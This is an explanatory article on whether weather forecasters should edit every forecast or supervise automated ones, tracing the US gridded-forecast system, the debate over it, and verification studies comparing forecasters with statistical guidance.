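# Should weather forecasters make every forecast or supervise automated ones?

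## What does it mean for a forecaster to be in the loop or over it?

A public weather forecast starts as a computer calculation, and in most weather services a trained forecaster then works on it. Meteorologists have argued about how much the forecaster should do since computer models arrived in the 1960s. Since the early 2000s the argument has centred on two ways of working, which meteorologists call being "in the loop" and "over the loop". A forecaster in the loop makes, edits or approves every forecast before it goes out. When the forecaster is over the loop, the automated forecast goes out by default while the forecaster watches it and changes it where needed.

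Whether forecasters are in the loop or over it determines how they spend most of a shift and what reaches the public when nobody notices an error. The difference can look slight because in both cases a person studies the same maps and can overrule the computer.

### From observations to publication

A forecaster's work begins with observations from ground stations, weather balloons, radars and satellites, which forecasters compare with one another and with the models. At this stage they mostly read data, but in some systems they can also add what the instruments or the software missed, such as by drawing the position of a front.

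Computers then take the observations as a starting state and calculate from physical equations how the atmosphere will evolve, a method called numerical weather prediction (NWP). Machine-learning models, which learn from past weather instead, now run alongside it. A forecaster could intervene at this stage by altering the starting state. Rose, Eck and colleagues report in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* that the company, a US commercial forecaster, ruled this out as a main tool when it redesigned its operation.

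A model that represents a steep valley as a gentle slope will get the valley's frosts wrong in much the same way every time. Post-processing uses statistics to correct these recurring errors. The classic method is Model Output Statistics (MOS), which dates from 1972. Meteorologists fit an equation relating the model's past output to what a station then measured, and apply it to today's output. Field forecasters resisted MOS at first. By 2004 it had become the accepted benchmark for judging human forecasts, David Ruth of the US National Weather Service wrote in *Translating Advances in Numerical Weather Prediction into Official NWS Forecasts*. A person can act at this step by choosing which models to combine and how much weight to give each one.

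The corrected numbers go onto a map grid, with one value for each point, weather element and period. Forecasters call an automated forecast that they start from "guidance". In the United States they edit their grids in the Graphical Forecast Editor, and the National Digital Forecast Database joins the local offices' grids into a national map. The National Weather Service's *Forecast Process* describes the routine. Forecasters raise or lower values over an area, redraw contours or assign a number outright. Once they have drawn the day's maximum and minimum temperatures, a procedure fills in the hourly ones. Another tool keeps the dewpoint (the temperature at which the air becomes saturated) from exceeding the air temperature. Forecasters also message neighbouring offices so that the joined map shows no sudden steps at the borders between their areas.

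Software then turns the finished grids into worded forecasts, icons and graphics. Forecasters can still adjust the wording before release, but doing so doesn't change the grid. If they lower the temperature in the grid itself, the change also appears in the text, the icon and every app that reads the grid.

### Default author, waiting and trigger

Three features separate the possible arrangements: who the default author is, whether publication waits for a person, and what triggers a human change.

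| | In the loop | Over the loop | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default author | The forecaster | The software | The software |
| Does publication wait for a person? | Yes | No | No |
| What triggers a human change? | The schedule: a forecaster works on every forecast | A forecaster's judgement that this forecast needs it | Nothing: people alter the software, never a single forecast |

The two roles differ in what the public gets if the forecaster does nothing: the latest automated forecast if the forecaster is over the loop, and an old forecast or a gap if the forecaster is in it. Ruth reported such gaps in the early period of US gridded forecasting, when 5 to 10 per cent of offices in the contiguous states failed to supply every required grid on an average day. Waiting for a forecaster also delays the forecast when all goes well. Rose and colleagues reported that human editing at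 The Weather Company added at least two hours between the model run and the published forecast. The system that replaced it in 2014 allowed forecasters no delay.

Suppose the forecast is for tomorrow's high in a coastal town. The model gives 78°F. Its forecasts there are usually 3 degrees too low, so post-processing raises the figure to 81. But a bank of sea fog lies offshore, the model handles fog badly, and a forecaster who knew about the fog would say 73.

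With a forecaster in the loop, the automated high of 81 goes no further than the forecaster's workstation. The forecaster opens the grid, which still shows 79 from the previous shift, sees fog on the satellite picture, and enters 73 along the coast. The hourly temperatures are adjusted to match, the neighbouring office agrees, the software writes "highs in the lower 70s", and the forecast goes out. On a day without fog, the forecaster goes through the same steps, perhaps to change 79 to 80.

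When the forecaster is over the loop, the automated forecast of 81 degrees reaches people's phones as soon as the computers finish. If the forecaster checks the coast and notices the fog, they change the forecast to 73, and users see the new number from then on. Anyone who looked earlier has planned for a hot day. If the forecaster is busy with thunderstorms three states away, the forecast stays at 81. On the day without fog, nobody changes the number.

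In the fully automated version, the forecast of 81 also stands unless a later model run accounts for the fog. Months later, a developer may notice repeated errors on foggy days and refit the correction.

Real systems mix these features. Ruth described the original plan for the US grid-editing software: forecasters would begin each cycle with a fresh "first guess" from the models, edit it where needed, and push a button to issue everything. The software would have produced the default forecast, but a person would still have had to publish it. In practice, forecasters kept their own previous grids and nudged them towards the new guidance, partly to preserve local detail that the models lacked. The default forecast therefore came from the forecaster on the previous shift, although the software and the way of issuing forecasts had not changed.

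A thunderstorm trial in Fort Worth, Texas, is even harder to classify. It used the Auto-Nowcaster, a system built at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) that predicts storms up to an hour ahead and issues a new prediction every six minutes. From March 2005, forecasters drew in boundaries, the lines along which surface winds converge and storms tend to form. Roberts, Fano and colleagues reported in *The Man-in-the-Loop (MITL) Nowcasting Demonstration* that forecasters typically entered the large-scale boundaries every two to three hours, so many of the six-minute updates must have gone out without new human input. By the tests of authorship and waiting, these forecasters were over the loop. But drawing boundaries was a regular duty of the shift, and the system used those boundaries to calculate its predictions, which is closer to being in the loop.

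Services also differ in what prompts a forecaster to change the automated forecast. Some write down the tests that a case must meet before the forecaster intervenes. This is called "forecast by exception", and a service can practise it whether or not someone must approve the forecast before release.

### Where the words came from

Meteorologists conducted most of this debate without using the terms "in the loop" and "over the loop". Harold Brooks, a researcher at the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, used a similar phrase in an undated essay based on figures from 1993, where he saw a "significant probability" that humans would be out of the forecasting loop within 20 years, except for presentation (Brooks, in *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*). People more often discussed the human "role". At the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting in Seattle in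 January 2004, Clifford Mass of the University of Washington gave a talk on the role of human forecasters (Mass (2004), in *The Role of Human Forecasters During the 21st Century*), and as many as 200 people attended a two-day forum on the same subject.

*The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) reports on that forum. It records a suggestion that meteorologists become "forecast managers" and compares them to airline pilots, who let a large aircraft fly itself and step in at critical times such as take-off, landing or a computer failure. This describes a forecaster over the loop, though not by that name. The National Weather Service's *Report of the Concept of Operations Tiger Team* (2005), an internal planning document, likewise proposed to free staff from routine forecasting so that they could advise decision makers during dangerous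 weather, on grounds of efficiency and workload.

"In the loop" was in use by 2004, when Ruth titled a section on grid editing "The human in the loop". "Over the loop" was in print by January 2007, in a progress report from the weather planners of NextGen, the US programme to rebuild air traffic control around satellites by 2025. In that report, *An Update on Activities of the Joint Planning and Development Office*, Andrews, Heuwinkel and colleagues listed among their aims highly automated aviation forecasting, with the forecaster "over the loop" to ensure quality "when necessary". They put "over the loop" in quotation marks, which suggests that they did not expect readers to know it.

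Aviation was a natural place for the idea to take hold because its forecasts were going to be used mainly by other computers. In AIN's *Weather services in the NextGen Era* (2008), an aviation trade article, Bruce Carmichael of NCAR gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that turbulence would cut capacity by 30 per cent in one block of air above Chicago. Traffic software would use that figure to reroute aircraft without a controller assessing the weather. Planners wanted to triple airspace capacity and saw the limits of human attention as the obstacle. The forecaster would monitor the system and add what it had missed, such as a weather boundary across the Texas Panhandle, for use in the next forecast cycle. The forecaster would not overwrite the forecast already issued, so this is a weaker power than the one in the coastal-town example.

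Researchers soon applied the new phrase to existing work. Roberts and colleagues had called the Fort Worth trial "Man-In-The-Loop", and a conference abstract from the same period, *A diagnostic approach for verification of nowcasts*, had used "forecasters-in-the-loop". By January 2008, *Evaluating the Performance of Different Synoptic Regime Settings on the NCAR Auto-Nowcaster*, by Nelson, Roberts and colleagues, called the trial the "Forecaster Over The Loop" demonstration. Forecasters could by then choose among seven rule sets for different weather patterns, but they were still drawing boundaries. The later study *Impacts of forecaster involvement on convective storm initiation and evolution nowcasting* used the "over" label for the whole trial, from 2005 to 2010, but described a forecaster who acted before the predictions went out. The name probably changed more because of NextGen's vocabulary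 than because of any change in the job.

In January 2009, Abelman and Miner (2009), in *The NOAA Forecast Process in the NextGen Era*, loosely defined a human over the loop as a forecaster who adjusts model output "as needed" and then uses the new data for various products. This definition covers when the forecaster intervenes, but not whether publication waits for the forecaster. According to Rose and colleagues, the concept was commonly "in the air" at professional meetings by 2015, when they were already running a system in which publication did not wait. Their introduction, however, mistakenly spells out HOTL, the abbreviation for "human over the loop", as "Human or Meteorologist in the Loop".

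River forecasters use "over the loop" more broadly. UCAR's *The OverTheLoop Streamflow Forecast Demonstration Project* says weather forecasting moved over the loop three decades earlier, when forecasters stopped analysing maps by hand and began to interpret NWP output. By that definition, almost every modern weather forecaster is over the loop, including one who edits every grid before release. Anyone comparing claims about the two roles therefore has to check who writes the forecast and whether it waits for a person's approval before release.

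### How to score a forecaster's changes

Verification means scoring forecasts against what later happened. Temperature forecasts are usually scored by mean absolute error, which averages the size of each day's difference between forecast and observation, regardless of sign. A forecaster's added value is the automated forecast's error minus the error of the edited forecast. It is negative when the edits make the forecast worse.

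A second measure, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared daily error, so one large miss counts more than several small ones. The choice of measure matters a good deal here. Suppose the automated forecast is wrong by 2°F on nine days and by 12°F on a tenth. One forecaster moves every forecast one degree closer to the actual temperature. Another leaves the nine ordinary days alone and reduces the error on the bust, as forecasters call a bad miss, from 12°F to 2°F.

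| | Automated | Shading every day | Fixing the bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on each of nine ordinary days | 2°F | 1°F | 2°F |
| Error on the tenth day | 12°F | 11°F | 2°F |
| Mean absolute error | 3.0°F | 2.0°F | 2.0°F |
| Root-mean-square error | 4.2°F | 3.6°F | 2.0°F |
| Forecasts changed | 10 days: none | 10 | 1 |

Measured by mean absolute error, both forecasters improved the forecasts by exactly one degree. Hardly anyone would notice one forecaster's small adjustments, but the other's single change spared people a badly wrong forecast. The root-mean-square error does differ between the two, but only because busts are so common in this example.

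Brooks made a similar comparison with real figures. In 1993 the American MOS forecasts of the next day's high and low were within 5°F of the observed temperature 85 per cent of the time and within 10°F more than 98 per cent of the time. A forecaster who moved every imperfect forecast one degree in the right direction would have cut the root-mean-square error by 17.4 per cent. One who corrected only the misses of more than 10°F, and corrected them perfectly, would have cut it by 11.1 per cent. Root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight, but they were so rare that the one-degree changes still reduced it more. Brooks thought these small changes were a waste of time, because an error of 5°F or less seldom matters to anyone except near freezing. Both forecasters are idealised, since nobody knows in advance which way the guidance will be wrong, but with real forecasters too, an average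 over all days can hide the value of correcting a rare large miss.

Storms need different measures, because a storm either happens or does not. Suppose forecasters predict 50 storms, 30 of them occur, and so do 10 others that they did not predict. The probability of detection is the share of actual storms that they predicted, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The false-alarm ratio is the share of predictions that failed, 20 out of 50, or 0.4. The critical success index is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, 30 out of 60, or 0.5. Participants in the Seattle forum doubted that such counts measure everything a forecaster contributes. Stuart and colleagues suggested also scoring broader statements, such as a forecast several hours ahead that rotating thunderstorms would form somewhere in an office's area.

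## Why did forecasters begin editing grids by hand, and who objected?

American forecasters began editing grids so they could stop typing. They had relied on words to reach the public since the country's first public forecast went out on 19 February 1871, as Rezek recalls in *Changing the Operational Paradigm with Interactive Forecast Preparation System*. Around 2000, a local office's main product was the zone forecast, a few lines of plain English about the next few days' weather in a group of counties. Forecasters typed much of the same information again for mariners, fire crews and emergency managers. Glahn and Ruth wrote in *The New Digital Forecast Database of the National Weather Service* that models had improved a great deal, but typing speed still limited what an office could put out.

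Harry Glahn, one of the two meteorologists who introduced MOS, had wanted to change this since the early 1990s. According to a National Weather Service profile, he hoped to free forecasters from typing hundreds of texts so that they could study complex and hazardous weather. The result was the Interactive Forecast Preparation System (IFPS), in which a forecaster would enter the forecast once, as numbers, and software would write the texts. The Forecast Systems Laboratory, a government laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, built the drawing part, the Graphical Forecast Editor (GFE). The idea for the National Digital Forecast Database (NDFD) came later, in about 2000.

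The database gave the project a second purpose, which soon became the main one. Companies that needed forecasts as numbers had been taking them straight from a model or from MOS, because the official forecast existed only as prose. Glahn and Ruth wanted to give them official numbers, which could be used to make, for example, an hour-by-hour forecast along the route of a cross-country drive. They expected these numbers to be more accurate than the automated ones because forecasters would have worked on them, which is why the service did not simply publish the models' own grids.

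Seventeen offices in three trial areas began preparing grids for the database in January 2002. Glahn reported in the National Weather Service's staff newsletter, *NOAA's NWS Focus* (2003), that every office was sending grids to the central server by February 2003. To count as ready, an office had to produce grids that software could turn into ten standard text products. The public got an experimental version of the database in June 2003, and the system went into regular operation in the 48 contiguous states that autumn. Alaska and the Pacific were due to follow by the end of the year but were delayed until 2004.

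### Three hundred grids

An office had to forecast seven days ahead on a grid with points no more than 5 km apart. The database held twelve weather elements when Ruth described it, and a complete forecast needed a separate map for each element at each of its time steps.

| Weather elements | Time step, days 1–3 | Time step, days 4–7 | Grids in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime maximum and night-time minimum temperature | 24 hours | 24 hours | 14 |
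| Chance of precipitation; wave height | 12 hours | 12 hours | 28 |
| Precipitation amount; snowfall amount | 6 hours | Not required | 24 |
| Temperature, dewpoint, wind direction, wind speed, sky cover, weather type | 3 hours | 6 hours | 240 |
| **Total** | | | **306** |

An inland office has no waves to forecast, which leaves 292 values per grid point. If its area is a square 250 km on a side, a 5 km grid has about 2,500 points and the whole forecast has about 730,000 values. Offices in mountainous country chose grids as fine as 1.25 km. At that spacing, the same square has 40,000 points and the forecast has nearly 12 million values.

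Nobody could enter these one at a time, and LeFebvre, Romberg and Hansen (2002) wrote in *Initializing Gridded Forecasts from Numerical Models* that drawing every map from scratch was "far too tedious and time consuming". Their software converted model output into starting grids of surface weather, which forecasters could copy in. But the models were much coarser than the grids. *Derivation of Sensible Weather* (Mathewson, 2000) gave typical model spacings of 30 to 80 km. One square of a 30 km model covers 36 squares of a 5 km grid, which in the mountains may include both a valley floor and a summit.

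IFPS filled in the missing detail with terrain data. A model calculates temperature at many levels of the atmosphere, so software that uses the true height of each grid point can interpolate a colder value for the summit than for the valley, even though the model treats them as one place. This handles the ordinary fall of temperature with height well enough, but it would not account for cold air draining into a particular valley on clear nights unless somebody programmed that in.

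Forecasters wrote such knowledge into "smart tools", short scripts that relate one weather element to another or to the terrain. One might, for example, lower night temperatures in particular valleys when the wind is light. The Boulder laboratory planned a central store where offices could share them.

### One edit, and two forecasters who agree

Scott and Proton, two forecasters in Anchorage, Alaska, showed in *The Necessity of a Coherent, and Consistent Forecast Methodology* how a simple change can go wrong. Suppose a forecaster decides that the temperature over part of the map is too high and lowers it by 8°F with a smart tool. Two points that were both at 60°F are now at 52°F. At the first, the dewpoint is 50°F, so the change causes no trouble. At the second, the dewpoint is 55°F, which is now above the air temperature and therefore physically impossible. The forecaster runs the checking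 tool, which lowers that dewpoint to 52°F.

The numbers are now valid, but temperature and dewpoint are equal at the second point, which means saturated air and possibly fog. The forecaster wanted only a cooler afternoon and wasn't trying to forecast fog. The cloud and weather-type grids, which nobody edited, may still show a clear sky. Scott and Proton complained that the tools checked only the arithmetic, not the physics, so a "corrected" grid could end up further from a possible state of the atmosphere. The forecaster then had to spend time finding and fixing the mismatch.

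In their second example, two forecasters, A and B, expect exactly the same weather. A completes every grid for the first day before starting on the second. B does temperature for the whole week, then wind for the whole week, and so on. They also use different smart tools and choose different grids to draw themselves (the "anchor" grids) and to leave for the software to interpolate.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both expect 60°F at noon, 61 at 3 p.m. and then a cold front that lowers the temperature to 52 by 6 p.m. If A draws only the noon and 6 p.m. grids and lets the software interpolate between them, the 3 p.m. value comes out at 56. B also draws the 3 p.m. grid and gets 61. Their published forecasts for 3 p.m. differ by 5 degrees even though they expect the same weather.

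Twelve hours later they swap places, and each applies their own method to the other's grids, which makes the two sets differ more. Real colleagues also seldom agree completely about the weather. By the time a forecast hour moves from day seven to the present, several people have edited it using different methods.

Neighbouring offices had disagreed before, but the differences were harder to notice when forecasts were written in words. One office could write "partly cloudy" and its neighbour "partly sunny" without anybody noticing a disagreement. On a colour map, the same difference appears as a straight line along a county border. The service dealt with these differences in stages. A national centre first discussed the overall weather pattern with the local offices. Neighbouring offices then compared grids, and the central server alerted both if the difference at their border exceeded an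 agreed limit. As a last resort, software could calculate a compromise.

Maximuk, who ran the office in Pleasant Hill, Missouri, one of the trial sites, thought the effort was doing some good. In *Working Together To Save Lives*, a staff article of April 2003, he wrote that the old rivalry between offices was fading and that forecasters were starting to think of an "NWS Forecast" instead of "my" forecast. Scott and Proton wanted to go further and have people draw fewer grids. In one version, the forecaster would draw only contours of rain and snow amount, and software would derive precipitation type, intensity and several other elements from them, which would keep those elements consistent with one another.

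IFPS already contained a tool with a similar aim. Boyer, a contractor at the service's development laboratory, described sliders that let a forecaster change how the software interprets the model. For example, a slider can move a threshold used to turn model output into a chance of rain. The software then recalculates the grids, keeping the model's continuity from place to place and hour to hour. Glahn and Ruth expected this method to spread as models improved, but it required more training. In 2003, forecasters at most offices drew on the map instead, which gave them direct control over every point.

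### Objections to the system, and the case for it

Clifford Mass objected while offices were still installing the system. In a 2003 article, *IFPS and the Future of the National Weather Service*, he wrote that it had "major conceptual and technical deficiencies" that threatened the service's ability to give the public skilful forecasts. Scott, Proton and colleagues quote the passage in *GFE*, a paper on what should replace the current way of editing, and adopt Mass's description of the editor as a tool to "draw" forecasts. Glahn, who published a reply to Mass, had made the case for the system with Ruth and made it again in 2005. Other meteorologists joined both sides, and they argued mainly about the detail in the grids, when forecasters should intervene, and how forecasters should use their time.

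Critics doubted that anyone could forecast in the detail the grids required. Scott and colleagues cite Reynolds, who pointed out in 2004 that forecasters were handling large numbers of grids at a scale too fine for anyone to resolve. Stuart and colleagues, citing Mass's article on the new system's problems, add that the system required more and more forecast elements, while forecasters had only a limited ability to recognise when they could improve on a model. Maximuk reported that working forecasters were also debating how much resolution was scientifically justified, especially in the later days of the forecast.

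Glahn (2005) argued in *Comments on "Implementation and Refinement of Digital Forecasting Databases"* that forecasters who know the terrain can supply detail that a fully automated or centralised system "cannot today provide". This is a fair argument for some kinds of detail. A frost hollow is in the same place every night, so a forecaster can put it on a day-six grid with some confidence even if the model has never resolved it. But a forecaster can only guess where a band of showers will be on day six to the nearest 5 km, because showers have no fixed location.

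The word "today" matters in Glahn's sentence because statistics can also learn the details that stay fixed. Ruth's laboratory was already preparing a version of MOS on the same 5 km grid, with fine-scale geography among its predictors. The National Weather Service's *Gridded MOS* (2004) said forecasters needed such guidance to produce accurate fine grids efficiently. Once it existed, local forecasters would have to improve on a map that already included much of the effect of valleys and hills. Ruth expected gridded MOS to be a much fairer measure of forecasters' skill than MOS for scattered stations.

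A separate disagreement was about the stage at which forecasters should intervene. Rain, wind and temperature at the ground depend on the whole depth of the atmosphere. A forecaster who thinks a storm will track further north has to edit the grid for each one separately, and the resulting surface maps no longer match any model's atmosphere. Charles Doswell, a US researcher on severe storms, thought a forecaster's insight would be more useful before the models run. Scott and colleagues wanted forecasters to correct the modelled atmosphere first and then derive the surface weather from it.

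The Met Office, the British weather service, provided a working precedent. Its forecasters had been altering model fields on screen for more than five years, using software that kept pressure, wind and temperature in physical balance and carried each change forward in time. But the software did not link precipitation to the other fields, so forecasters had to move areas of rain with cut-and-paste tools. The Anchorage group had built editing tools for a similar method inside the GFE but had no forecast results yet. The group objected to editing surface grids, but its plan would have kept forecasters just as busy, so it gave only limited support to people who wanted forecasters to intervene less.

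The system's builders conceded more on time than on any other objection. In 2003 Glahn and Ruth wrote that forecasters would spend less time preparing products and use the time saved for scientific analysis. A year later Ruth reported that many offices had not found this to be true. The volume of data could be overwhelming, and forecasters in mountainous regions had to rewrite the automated text as well as edit the grids. Offices rearranged shifts, gave some of the grids to technicians, or divided the week among several forecasters. Ruth also listed inconsistencies between offices and weak results for the later days and the hourly elements.

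Ruth did not conclude that the service should go back. In Ruth's revised account, the main benefit was the digital data themselves, which users could not get any other way. That is a strong argument for publishing grids, but it doesn't establish that a person must edit all of them, since software could also produce digital data. The case for editing by hand depended on forecasters improving the grids, and in 2004 the service had no agreed gridded record of the actual weather to measure that improvement against.

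Ruth also warned that direct editing "may become infeasible", even with smart tools, as grids became finer and the service added more elements, probabilities and perhaps upper-air forecasts for aviation. Ruth's laboratory was working on tools that would let a forecaster adjust a whole set of model forecasts at once.

### The Seattle forum

Forecasters discussed these questions on 12 and 13 January 2004, at the forum in Seattle that Stuart and colleagues wrote up. The Canadian weather service had held a similar forum the year before. The organisers divided the participants at random into eight groups, one for each issue, and rotated individuals through all eight so that no single faction would dominate the discussion of any issue. Participants then discussed the results in an open session. The write-up, by nine people from the National Weather Service, the Air Force, universities and private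 companies, reports themes but no vote counts, so words such as "many" are the organisers' impressions.

Participants readily agreed on what makes a good forecaster, naming nearly 20 traits that ranged from skill with new technology to the stamina for shift work. They also agreed, across age groups and across public, private and military employers, that model output only approximates the truth and should serve as guidance. There was fairly wide agreement that forecasters could add much to the coarse models of the day on a fine grid at every forecast range, a view closer to Glahn's than to Mass's.

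Participants could not agree on when guidance helps most. Some said in the first six hours, some from 12 to 48 hours, and others beyond two days. The disagreement matters because a service that wants to leave part of the forecast to software has to decide which part. Participants were also divided about probabilities. One proposal was to replace percentages, which much of the public misunderstands, with low, medium and high chances. But according to the write-up, users with money at stake want a figure they can calculate with.

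Many people disliked the idea of a forecast with no human involvement. The suggestion that meteorologists become "forecast managers" intrigued the organisers, but they did not report a consensus for it. More people expected forecasters to become communicators and interpreters, who would spend less time constructing the forecast and more time helping people use it.

In the complaint most relevant to grid editing, forecasters in the National Weather Service and elsewhere said that producing graphics and text could dominate a shift at the expense of diagnosis, which means working out what the atmosphere is doing and why. Stuart and colleagues distinguish experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in diagnosis, and they cite research finding that forecasters with diagnostic experience add the most value when high-impact weather is near. A forecaster could become very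 quick with the GFE and gain little diagnostic experience. The organisers recommended that forecasters continue training in both science and production throughout their careers. They also reported that forecasters in general lacked understanding of some aspect of the models, and they blamed a shortage of time for study more than unwillingness to learn.

This complaint reflects how forecasters felt in January 2004, only a few months after the new system came into operation, and learning difficult software takes up people's day. Motta (2004), a trainer in the service, told the same meeting in *Interactive Forecast Preparation System Training in the National Weather Service* that many things forecasters used to take for granted had become new challenges. Practice would ease some of these difficulties, but it would do less to reduce the work created by the 300 grids.

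### Why probabilities would be harder to improve

Mass spoke on 14 January, the day after the forum closed. In the talk's abstract, Mass moved the argument from grids of single values to grids of probabilities, which Mass expected to come from ensembles, sets of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. If rain falls in 12 runs out of 40, the raw chance of rain is 30 per cent. Meteorologists then calibrate these figures against past weather, so that rain falls on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance. Mass argued that people would find such forecasts very difficult to improve.

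The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better. For example, a calibrated ensemble might give a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, with rain falling on 30 of them.

| What the forecaster does | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Leaves all 100 days at 30 per cent | 0.21 |
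| Raises all 100 days to 40 per cent | 0.22 |
| Raises 50 days to 40 per cent and lowers 50 to 20 per cent, and rain falls on 20 and 10 of them | 0.20 |

A forecaster who raises the chance of rain on a general feeling that the ensemble is too dry makes the forecast worse, because calibration has already removed that sort of error. To improve the score, the forecaster has to pick out the days when rain is more likely than the ensemble's forecast, which takes information about those days that the ensemble lacks. Experience also helps very little. A forecaster who changes a high of 81 to 73 learns the next day whether the change was right, but one who raises the chance of rain from 30 per cent to 40 learns almost nothing if it rains. It would take a long record of such changes to show whether they help.

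Mass did leave forecasters a role in the first 12 hours, when they can recognise patterns that software misses in radar and satellite pictures. In the table's terms, these pictures are the extra information the forecaster uses to sort the days. For longer ranges, Mass expected forecasters to give up some of the prediction and spend more time explaining forecasts to users. This is fairly close to what Glahn had wanted in the 1990s, when the new software was meant to free forecasters for dangerous weather. The two men disagreed about whether a person still had to work on the remaining six and a half days of the forecast.

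The American Meteorological Society's *84th AMS Annual Meeting* also included a comparison of the National Weather Service's forecasts with MOS, which Jeffrey Baars, Mass and Mark Albright presented on 15 January 2004. The dispute over added value depended on this kind of test.

Opinion inside the service moved some way towards the critics. The IFPS Science Steering Team (2007), which the service had set up to deal with scientific problems in the system, proposed a common approach to days four to seven, partly so that forecasters could shift effort to high-impact weather in the first three days, but it still based its plans on the grids. Mass (2018) wrote that forecasters were still "laboriously editing forecast grids" fifteen years after the original article, and called on the service to retire IFPS, put its resources into better post-processing and find forecasters a different role. Mass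 thought that in perhaps ten years, more sophisticated post-processing would leave people unable to contribute directly to the forecast.

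## Do forecasters' edits make forecasts more accurate?

Within months of the new database's launch, critics tested Glahn and Ruth's expectation that official forecasts would be more accurate than automated ones. Baars, Mass and Albright's *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* compared the two for 30 US cities from 1 July to 3 November 2003. Each city had its own forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather. The comparison covered high and low temperatures and the chance of rain, up to 48 hours ahead. The automated forecasts were MOS forecasts from four American models and a fifth that averaged the four.

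| Forecast | Mean absolute error, temperature | Official error compared with it | Brier score, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, by forecasters | 2.35°F | | 0.094 |
| Average of the four MOS forecasts | 2.29°F | 3% larger | 0.090 |
| MOS from the AVN model | 2.56°F | 8% smaller | 0.093 |
| MOS from the MRF model | 2.61°F | 10% smaller | 0.093 |
| MOS from the Eta model | 2.65°F | 11% smaller | 0.096 |
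| MOS from the NGM model | 2.68°F | 12% smaller | 0.101 |

On temperature, the forecasters beat each of the four MOS forecasts, by up to 12 per cent, but lost to the average of the four. Averaging works because the models' errors partly cancel. If one forecast is 4°F too warm and another is 2°F too cold, their average is only 1°F too warm. Someone could therefore truthfully claim that either the forecasters or MOS did better, depending on which comparison they used.

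The forecasters did worse by 0.06°F, a difference too small for anyone to notice, and it came entirely from night-time lows. They predicted the first day's high slightly better, with an error of 2.04°F against 2.10°F. Official forecasts were also too warm or too cool at the same times as the averaged MOS, but by a little less. Baars and colleagues took this as a sign that forecasters relied heavily on MOS and knew its biases.

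Those four months were mostly in the warm season, when the weather is less disturbed. *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005) therefore covered a full year, August 2003 to August 2004, at 29 sites. This time the average combined three MOS forecasts, and it equalled or beat the forecasters at nearly every site. Weighting each model by its recent performance at that station made the average more accurate still.

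### Beating one model and beating a blend

Comparing official forecasts with a better single model can reverse the conclusion about whether forecasters' edits help, as easily as comparing them with an average can. *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) compared official forecasts for one to seven days ahead with two versions of MOS at 79 US stations, from September 2012 to September 2014. One version used the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American global model, and the other used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

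The forecasters predicted the chance of rain more accurately than the American MOS but less accurately than the European one. They were slightly more accurate than the European MOS for daytime highs, but less accurate for night-time lows, hourly temperature and dewpoint, especially later in the week. The European MOS was also more reliable when it gave high chances of rain, whereas the forecasters' high chances were too low.

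Neither comparison was quite fair. Changes to the GFS in 2010 and 2011 had altered its typical errors, but the American MOS was still correcting the old ones, which made it easier for the forecasters to beat. The European MOS was still experimental, and the service did not plan to supply it routinely until mid-2015. Losing to it showed that better automation was possible, but not that the forecasters had made the guidance they were using worse.

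Where forecasts are scored also affects the results. Huntemann and colleagues compared the official forecast for the nearest square of a 5 km grid with a station's thermometer reading. MOS had an advantage because meteorologists had fitted it to that thermometer, whereas in the mountains the grid square might represent a different height. The official grid changed to 2.5 km squares in August 2014, too late to affect most of the comparison.

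The National Blend of Models (NBM), an automated mix of many corrected models, became operational in January 2016 as a common starting point for US forecasters. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka (2016) reported in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations* that the Blend generally beat the official forecast grids. But they scored both against the gridded analysis of observed weather that the developers had used to tune the Blend, which again favoured the Blend.

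*Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (Mass, 2018) gives the service's own scores for forecast sites around the country. The Blend's temperature forecasts were at least as good as the forecasters' out to 168 hours, and its 12-hour precipitation forecasts were better. Mass also compared forecasts for Denver, Seattle and Washington, and the service's official forecast was not among the top four there over the previous month or year. The leading companies let automated forecasts run and had people supervise them. This is weak evidence for supervision itself, because Mass attributed the companies' lead to better post-processing.

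### The same forecasters against several baselines

The Weather Prediction Center in College Park, Maryland, provides a cleaner test because its forecasters were measured against weak and strong baselines at the same time. The centre forecasts rainfall for the whole country and prepares gridded forecasts of temperature and other variables for days three to seven. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined both rainfall and temperature forecasts.

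For rain, the threat score, also called the critical success index, measured how well forecasters had drawn the areas that would get at least an inch in 24 hours. Over two decades, the forecasters' score for first-day forecasts was 20 to 40 per cent better than those of two American models, the GFS and the North American Mesoscale model. From 2008 to 2012 it was 5 to 15 per cent better than the European model's. The GFS's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but at its long-term rate of improvement it would still have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' level.

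Novak and colleagues then compared the forecasters with an automated blend of model forecasts in 2011 and 2012. The software gave more weight to a smooth average of many runs where the models disagreed about the rain, and kept more detail from a few high-resolution models where they agreed. It then corrected for the models' tendency to produce too much or too little rain, and used maps of normal rainfall to add the effect of mountains. In 2012, its scores for an inch of rain did not differ significantly from the forecasters' for day one or day three, although its forecasts were ready about an hour earlier for day one and nearly four hours earlier for day three.

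The benefit of forecasters' corrections is even clearer in the temperature scores. From 2007 to 2012, at up to 448 places, forecasters' predicted highs for days three to seven were 7 to 9 per cent more accurate than MOS from the previous night's GFS run. They were also 4 to 5 per cent more accurate than MOS from the next run, which came out four hours after the forecasters issued theirs. Fresher information is therefore unlikely to explain all of their lead over the earlier MOS, which came out eight hours before their forecasts.

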